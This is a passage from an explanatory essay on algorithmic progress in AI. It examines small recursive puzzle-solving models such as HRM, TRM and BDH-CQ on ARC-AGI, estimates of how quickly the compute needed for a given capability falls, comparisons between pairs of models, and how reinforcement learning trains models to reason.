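The repeated answers contributed much more. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with many rounds scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had to answer in a single pass. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs on grid puzzles and finds that simpler transformers with repeated steps also correct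 their errors gradually, while two designs without the repetition barely improve.

ARC Prize also tested how much HRM learned from other puzzles. It removed 560 of the 960 training puzzles and kept only the 400 that HRM would have to solve. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from practising on the test puzzles' own examples. HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose code was absent from its training, so anyone with a new puzzle has to retrain it first.

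### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with one network of only two layers, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The version for ARC has 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer, y, and working notes, z. It updates z six times using the puzzle, y and the current z, then uses z to revise y. It runs this cycle three times before producing an answer, and can repeat the whole process up to 16 times.

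Jolicoeur-Martineau tested these choices on Sudoku. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard puzzles with both y and z, 71.9% with everything in one state, and 77.6% with z split into several states. She concluded that the useful distinction is between an answer and the reasoning behind it, and that a brain-like hierarchy is unnecessary. Even this distinction may be too specific, since *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later design based on the conjecture that y helps by giving the network access to earlier steps.

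Changing the training method made the biggest difference. HRM's training traced each error back through only the last two of six internal steps. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the model's internal states have stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found they probably hadn't. Tracing errors through a full round of updates raised accuracy on Sudoku from 56.5% to 87.4%.

TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training took about three days on four Nvidia H100 GPUs. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU, it used at most about 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the compute in Grok 4's training run. But TRM uses the same puzzle codes and altered copies as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that voting over the altered copies accounts for a substantial part of TRM's score.

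These networks learn from few distinct puzzles, but they also need far more practice than a person does. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 100,000 training epochs, or passes through the training puzzles, each for HRM, TRM and its own variant with 2 million parameters.

Making TRM larger made it worse. With four layers instead of two, and fewer repetitions to keep the compute similar, its Sudoku score dropped from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises its training examples when it has so few of them. TRM's small size therefore suits small datasets, and doesn't show that a general AI's knowledge could fit into 7 million parameters. No single version worked best on every task, since the one that scored 87.4% on Sudoku solved none of the mazes.

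### BDH-CQ

A newer design removes HRM's need for retraining. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduced BDH, a type of network from the AI company Pathway that is loosely inspired by the brain. In Lorica's interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues that putting every step of reasoning into words is inefficient. In August 2026 the company published results for a puzzle-solving version of BDH with 150 million parameters.

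Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, explain that the system processes a puzzle's worked examples one by one and uses each to update a memory, S. Its parameters stay fixed. It then solves the new grid by repeatedly updating a separate workspace, H:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, example t), for each example;
Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S), for each round of reasoning.

After the last round, BDH-CQ converts H into an answer. Because S holds what the system has learned about the current rule, the system can attempt a new puzzle without further training.

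BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That is lower than TRM's score, but BDH-CQ was not trained on the examples from those puzzles. Pathway did train it on many similar puzzles, drawn from the official ARC training set, several large computer-generated collections and the company's own private examples. Two people from outside the company reproduced the score without access to the parameters. The paper calls their audit independent, but both are also co-authors of the paper.

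Engdahl and colleagues then made new puzzles to see how far the system could extend a rule. After examples in which a line grew by one to three squares, it correctly extended lines by up to eight squares every time. It did less well at sorting bars by height. After examples with two to four bars, it almost always sorted five correctly, but it solved only 8 of 24 puzzles with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. When the researchers added a worked example with eight bars, which a person who understood the rule would hardly need, the system solved 13 of another 24 eight-bar puzzles, compared with none without that example.

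BDH-CQ had similar trouble combining some rules. It correctly rotated a pattern and moved it to a marked place in all 72 tests. It also reflected a pattern correctly in all 72, but succeeded in only 47 when it had to both reflect and move it. It swapped two colours correctly in 26 tests, but in none when it also had to move the pattern. It seems to have learned a useful set of operations that it can choose from and partly combine, but it is still some way from being able to learn any simple rule.

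### Comparing like with like

Press coverage focused mostly on BDH-CQ's low price. Pathway calculated a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle from the GPU's rental price. In another run in the same paper, BDH-CQ solved the same number of puzzles at $0.00265 each. The table compares BDH-CQ with other systems. The prices for general models come from TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | Does the cost include training? |
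|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | $1.48 | Yes |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | $1.76 | Yes |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | $0.0007–0.0027 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | Undisclosed | 34.2% | $0.008 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 97–98% | About $0.50–0.60 | No |

BDH-CQ is 3 to 11 times cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, but scores slightly lower. Part of the cost difference may be because OpenAI's price also has to cover its other expenses, while Pathway counted only hardware costs. The small networks' scores come from public puzzles, whereas ARC Prize verifies scores on hidden ones. HRM scored 9 points lower on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones.

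More importantly, running costs don't measure training compute, and Pathway has kept its full training method secret. HRM and TRM look expensive in the table only because the cost of each run includes training, which was very cheap by industry standards.

When HRM appeared, it could fairly be said to beat some leading language models, but that is no longer true. The best general models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, and they can also write software and answer questions about law. They have probably been trained on many ARC-like puzzles too, so both they and the small models had special preparation. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 7.8%, while GPT-5.2, released a couple of months later, scored 52.9%.

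The new designs look less impressive when compared with another small model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and nearly matched it on ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM and TRM, it trained on the examples from the test puzzles. The whole run cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 puzzles.

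In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported a much better result with a transformer of 75 million parameters. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one H100. Cognizant adapted the model to the puzzles, for example by encoding each square's row and column, but did not give it HRM's or TRM's repeated internal steps.

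In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for short rules with the help of hand-built pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, well above HRM and TRM, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. They don't recommend going back to AI without neural networks, but their result shows how well a system can do on these puzzles with built-in knowledge of coloured grids and almost no computation.

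Together, these results are good evidence that a developer who prepares specifically for ARC-AGI-1 needs little compute to do well on it, but poor evidence that a new architecture is responsible. They also don't show that general AI would need little compute, just as a phone chess program that can beat any human player doesn't show that general AI could run on a phone.

### HRM as a language model

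The most relevant evidence comes from an attempt to train HRM on something broader. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters built around the same two-speed design. The researchers trained it on 40 billion distinct tokens of questions, instructions and answers, using about 10²¹ FLOP. Training took 46 hours on 16 GPUs and cost about $1,500.

HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. These scores are close to or better than those of several open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, whose training used 96 to 432 times as much compute. If HRM's design had produced all of that reduction in compute, it would be an enormous algorithmic advance.

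However, the researchers changed the training as well as the design. They trained the model to predict only the answers, whereas a language model normally learns to predict all the text. They also let it interpret each word of a question using the whole question, instead of only the earlier words. The next table shows the effects of these changes separately. Each model used the same amount of training compute.

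| Model and training | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, predicts all the text | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| The same, predicts only answers | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| The same, and uses the whole question at once | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| HRM with both training changes | 60.7% | 56.2% |

About three-fifths of the improvement on each test came before the researchers introduced HRM, but the design still helped. A smaller HRM trained with half the compute scored 50.3% on MATH, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary transformer in the third row, and also beat that transformer on a test of school mathematics. This implies a compute-equivalent gain of at least two on those tests, which is valuable but far less than 432.

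Training data probably explains much of the remaining difference. All four models in the table learned from a dataset made up largely of exercises and answers, which resembles the tests more closely than ordinary web text does. Other models wrote some of those answers, and the 10²¹ FLOP figure doesn't include the compute used to produce them. The comparison with open models also favours these four, because companies often train small models on far more text than is efficient, knowing that a small model is cheap to run.

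The researchers checked whether the training data contained questions from the tests. They found a statistically significant effect on only one, a reading test called DROP, and the model still scored 81.1% on the DROP questions that were not in its data. Copying therefore doesn't explain the results. But the developers warn in their description of the model, *HRM Text 1B*, that it follows instructions unevenly and less well than a comparable model trained to follow them.

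TRM did not scale as well. At 1 billion parameters its training became unstable, and it scored 44.1% on MATH. The researchers had reduced the number of repetitions to match the training compute, which they think caused the instability. A version with 0.6 billion parameters was stable but needed about twice as much compute as an HRM of that size to reach similar scores. Using a single network had improved accuracy on Sudoku, so a design that performs better on a thousand puzzles can still perform worse on language.

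### What would count as evidence of generality?

HRM and TRM are trained from scratch for each kind of puzzle. A more general success would need one trained network that could handle many kinds of problem, including some its developers had not prepared it for. The network would also have to learn unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, with any extra training counted in the computing power used. BDH-CQ partly meets the second requirement, but only for coloured-grid puzzles, and Pathway plans to try mathematics and ARC-AGI-3. HRM-Text is broader, but it has only matched modest language models on standard tests.

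Developers would also need to show that the advantage holds as models grow. Engdahl and colleagues mention early experiments with models of 1 billion to 600 billion parameters that follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but give no measurements. Even if they are right, a model that improves with size as a transformer does would not necessarily need less compute. Wang, Liu and colleagues leave models above 1 billion parameters to future work.

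A useful experiment would train HRM and a well-tuned transformer on the same general data with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. If HRM's compute-equivalent gain stayed at two, it would be worth about six months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of 3.6 times a year. If the gain rose to 100 at the largest size, HRM would be a scale-dependent improvement with major consequences for a run as large as Grok 4's. The gain might also disappear. At HRM-Text's prices, each run with 10²³ FLOP would cost roughly $150,000, which a well-funded company could afford.

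## How fast is algorithmic progress?

HRM's design roughly halved the compute a language model needed to reach some test scores. How much that matters depends on how fast the rest of the field is improving. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, based on one study from 2024. Over five years, the lowest of these rates would cut the compute needed by a factor of 32, and the highest by a factor of nearly 800 million.

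### Measuring a single improvement

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain formally. Suppose a developer uses an old method, A, with training compute C. A new method, A′, has a compute-equivalent gain of f(C) if

performance of A′ with compute C/f(C) = performance of A with compute C.

A "method" here includes the network's design, the training settings and the balance between parameters and data. Writing the gain as a function of C allows it to vary with scale. The table gives invented test scores for an old method and two new ones, P and Q.

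| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 10²² | 20 | 23 | 40 |
| 10²³ | 30 | 33 | 60 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 43 | 80 |

P always scores 3 points more than the old method. The old method gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, so it would need about twice as much compute (a factor of 10^0.3) to match P. This factor is the same for a run of any size.

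Q is scale-dependent. To score 20, the old method needs 10²² FLOP and Q needs 10²¹, a tenfold gain. To score 40, the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP and Q needs 10²², a hundredfold gain. Any single figure for Q's gain therefore needs a stated score or run size. If developers adopted Q and then made their training runs larger every year, its measured gain would rise every year without any improvement to Q itself. Some real methods are more extreme than Q. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) allows for improvements that don't help a small run, or even make it worse, but greatly help a large one.

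Researchers seldom have complete curves like these, so Davidson and colleagues looked for cases in which a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. If the smaller model used 10²³ FLOP and the larger one 10²⁴, the gain is at least 10, provided the two models are otherwise alike.

### Following the cheapest models

The most direct way to estimate a yearly rate is to choose a level of performance and find, at each date, the model that has reached it with the least compute so far. Researchers then plot the logarithm of that compute against the release date and fit a line to the points, whose slope gives the rate.

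*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition. By 2019, a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times cheaper.

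The result depends partly on how efficiently the first model, AlexNet, was trained. Its developers passed the training images through it more times than necessary. If they had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold improvement.

Language models seem to have improved much faster. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied models released from 2023 to 2025. He chose a dozen score levels on an index that averages ten tests, and estimated how quickly the computing power needed to train a model to each level fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year. When he gave more weight to the levels he trusted most, the average was 57, which he rounded to 60.

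The individual lines ranged from a twofold fall per year to an almost 30,000-fold one. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level about a week later with far less compute. xAI had used a lot of compute, and Anthropic probably had the better method before Grok 3 came out, so the line does not reflect a tenfold improvement made in that week.

One reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for most of the result, since their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average dropped from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method was unreliable because its answers were so scattered, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for catching up.

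Mistakes in the data can also exaggerate the rate. The line goes through the models that used the least compute, so if a model's compute is underestimated, it is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year, largely because of a few such errors.

Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The later model scored higher with about one-eleventh of the training compute, which fits a roughly 60-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score. But some of the compute saved in training went into running the model, because it reasons at length before answering. It generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the earlier model.

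More importantly for general AI, Scher measured how fast developers match a capability that someone has already reached. Matching it can be easier than reaching it first, because followers know the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. A developer trying to build the first general AI has none of these advantages. Scher did not estimate how fast better methods produce new capabilities from the same compute, and that rate could be quite different.

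### Fitting a statistical model

The other approach uses all the models at once, including those that set no record for efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), started from the Chinchilla formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They assumed that each parameter and token becomes steadily more useful as methods improve. With T as the number of years since a starting date, their main version is

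error = A/(N × exp(gT))ᵅ + B/(D × exp(hT))ᵝ.

Here g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of g + h even if N and D stay the same. For example, if g were 0.5 and h were 0.6, effective compute would grow by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

They fitted this formula and many variants of it to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' errors in predicting standard collections of text. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 a year, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

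The estimate depends on the method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a similar statistical study of image recognition from 2022, which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

If the trend for language models held from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic improvements by 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that this figure is an extrapolation, and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a millionfold. Together, these give a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-fifths of that increase came from the growth in compute, through hardware and spending. So compute did more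 than algorithms to improve language models over this period, and the researchers found that the contribution of algorithms had been shrinking.

### Combining many tests

Prediction error is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most individual tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then used the equation

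capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Enough public data existed for only three families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

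Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gave a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models alone gave 20. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range was 1 to 50. Estimating k from all the models together gave about 3. The researchers think this estimate is biased downwards, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20. Following the cheapest models, as Scher did, gave a median of 10 and a range of 2 to 400.

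The same equation implies that if training runs stopped growing, capability would still rise by an estimated 0.3 units a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the actual rate. This gives some support to the main-driver claim, but it assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally. Ho, Denain and colleagues didn't have enough data to test the assumption, and controlled experiments on individual methods have cast doubt on it.

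### Whitfill's criticism

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some have better methods than others, and that a developer decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work. If the quality of a developer's methods is related to the size of its training runs, the estimated rate of progress will be wrong.

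The error can make estimates of algorithmic progress too high or too low. Suppose companies with better methods also use more data. An analyst who sees only the data will attribute too much of the improvement over the years to larger datasets, and so underestimate algorithmic progress.

If companies with better methods use less data, the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too high. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI's product with a modest dataset, so Anthropic has no reason to pay for a bigger one. xAI uses a huge dataset and still comes second. An analyst comparing the two would conclude that extra data hardly helps, and would therefore attribute almost all the improvement over time to better methods.

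Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. In the formula, β measures how much extra data helps, and h, the growth of data efficiency, is the improvement over time divided by β. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, β is about 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04, so if the experiments are right, their estimate of h is about nine times too high.

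Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would turn a factor of 3 a year into 3^(1/9), or about 1.13, so the compute needed for a given performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Smaller biases also had large effects in Whitfill's simulations. When the true growth of data efficiency was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between data and methods produced estimates of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

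Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models they studied. Such slow progress is also hard to reconcile with cases like Qwen's, even allowing for the extra reasoning and for what small models can learn from larger ones. The *Rosetta Stone* study partly avoids the problem by estimating k from models with the same training method, but that leaves it with only 12 models. Whitfill's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust the narrower intervals, but weak evidence that progress has been nine times slower.

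### Reinforcement learning and other later training

Most of these estimates mainly concern pre-training, a language model's initial training on text. Developers then post-train the model, which includes training it on human-written answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from post-training. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, and the later ones capture only part of its effect.

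The main obstacle is that companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. If a database lists only the first figure, the model appears twice as efficient to train as it was. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data, but he names Grok 4 as one that used much more. The problem will get worse if other companies also use that much compute for post-training.

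A yearly trend also requires comparable results from several years, and large-scale reinforcement learning for language models is recent. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone*, reviewed the available figures in February 2026. One analysis found that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. That is a single jump, and nobody knows how often to expect another. Anthropic has published an informal estimate that post-training improves by a factor of 3 a year, but without a supporting calculation. An older study found that the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning systems doubled every 5 to 18 months, but sample efficiency measures only how much experience a system needs and leaves out the compute needed to learn from it.

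It is also hard to tell how far the gains extend beyond the tests. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Those tasks are also easy to put in a test, so it may raise test scores more than it improves other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' results on tests that leading companies report with their results on tests that the companies don't. Models seemed slightly more capable on the reported tests, by about two or three months' worth of progress, but the difference could be due to chance. This gives some reassurance about the companies' choice of tests, but it can't show how models perform at work that no test covers.

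### How fast, then?

After reviewing the evidence, Ho guessed that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, counting post-training, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He said that his answer might change from day to day. The table compares his estimate with the others.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
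| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models, 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher's overall judgement | Catching up with existing capabilities | 20 | 2–200 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |

Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest rapid progress. But the estimates are less independent than they look, because he led two of the studies and Scher used Epoch AI's figures for training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by Byrnes, lists three figures that seem to agree more closely: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4 times a year, and a study of AI prices that found about 3 times a year. The price study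 measures how quickly the cost of running a model falls, not the cost of training one.

The evidence supports a several-fold yearly fall in the computing power needed for capabilities that already exist, but it is much weaker for the frontier. Ho himself finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone produce a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and larger training runs may account for much of the difference.

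Whether algorithms are now the main source of growth in effective compute depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about 41% of the growth in effective compute if they improve threefold a year, and about 59% if they improve tenfold.

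The uncertainty matters just as much for forecasts of self-accelerating AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without additional hardware or human researchers, and they did in 49% of the simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of the uncertainty about the outcome than knowing everything else in the model. The percentages may be too high because the model leaves out limits on the compute needed for training and experiments.

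If training runs stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would determine how long developers had to wait for general AI. Suppose today's methods would need 10³¹ FLOP to produce it (an invented figure), while training runs stayed at 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4's. Better algorithms would have to cut the requirement by a factor of 20,000. That would take about 14 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 2 each year, just over 4 years at a factor of 10, and two and a half years at a factor of 50. It would take about 80 years at the factor of 1.13 that Whitfill's correction implies. These figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after training runs stopped growing, but the estimated rates come from years when the largest runs grew rapidly.

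## Has AI improved when training compute did not grow?

The AI industry as a whole has kept enlarging its training runs, but some developers have released a better model that took no more training compute than an older one. These releases are rough natural experiments, and judging them requires knowing what else changed, including how much computing power the developer used outside the final training run.

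The table compares four pairs of models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of tests into a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Most of the figures come from the data Epoch AI used in September 2026.

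| Newer model | Older model | ECI, newer | ECI, older | Training compute of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 150.0 | 137.6 | Probably less |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 133.1 | 129.0 | About a twelfth |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-3 | 136.8 | Roughly 105 | About the same |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 142.7 | 129.4 | Probably under 20% more |

The score of 105 is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 itself has no score. The 105 comes from an older edition of the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and has an uncertainty range of 80 to 112.

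### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took about 10²⁶ FLOP, around a fifth of Grok 4's compute. These estimates come from outside OpenAI.

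GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and was mainly an attempt at scaling. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that it had more pre-training than GPT-4o and similar post-training. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. It estimates from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes how much that increase should have helped, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. Scaling was still working, and GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Just over five months later, GPT-5 scored another 12 points higher with a smaller training run.

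The main change was in post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI gives an illustration in round numbers: with the new post-training methods, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training.

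OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, practice tasks and computing power for experiments, since a larger model takes longer to run through each task, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. If so, GPT-5's smaller training run was a commercial compromise. GPT-5 shows that better training can matter more than a larger run, but a larger run with the same methods might have produced an even better model.

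### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

US export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and scored 4 points higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

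Most of the saving comes from one design choice. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, of which only a few work on any one token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. Only active parameters count towards the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, and both models learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

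Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first result is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Llama. DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic for some calculations and a form of attention that needs less memory. Those techniques make better use of each GPU without necessarily reducing the number of operations.

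Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 overstates the progress in algorithms, because mixtures of experts were already in use when Meta chose a design without one. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early reasoning model it had built on an older network, and V3's GPU hours leave out the compute used to make that model.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 3 points higher, at 140.6. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. The commenter classes it as a non-reasoning model, so long reasoning before each answer is unlikely to explain the result. But the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a guess, and Moonshot could learn from what leading companies had already shown to be possible.

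### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b in 2025. Epoch AI reports that both took about the same amount of compute to train, and that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on the knowledge test MMLU. It calculates that the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year between the two releases, or by a factor of about 30 to 3,000 over the five years.

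This pair is the closest of the four to a test at fixed training compute. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, scores almost as high as GPT-4.5, although the range of uncertainty around its score is wide. But gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before answering, which GPT-3 wasn't trained to do. By 2025 OpenAI also had much larger models that could write or filter training data for a small one, and the small model's total wouldn't include any computing power they used for this.

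### How a model learns to reason at length

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The developer starts with a pre-trained model and may train it on written examples of reasoning. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a programming task with tests the code must pass.

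The model makes several attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, the computer then calculates

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of all attempts at that problem.

It adjusts the parameters to make the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Then it repeats the process with new attempts.

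In an invented example, a model answers immediately in 90% of its attempts and is right in 20% of those. In the other 10%, it writes out the steps and checks them, and is right half the time. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, so careful attempts have an average advantage of 0.27 and quick ones −0.03. Training therefore makes careful attempts more common, although nobody has told the model to check its work or rewarded it for writing more. Once most attempts are careful, training favours whatever distinguishes the successful ones, such as trying a second method when the first fails.

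Writing out the steps helps because every extra token gives the model another pass through its fixed number of layers. With this training method, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

This is an algorithmic change because the developer can change what the training rewards while keeping the same network and nearly the same training compute.

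### How much was reasoning training worth?

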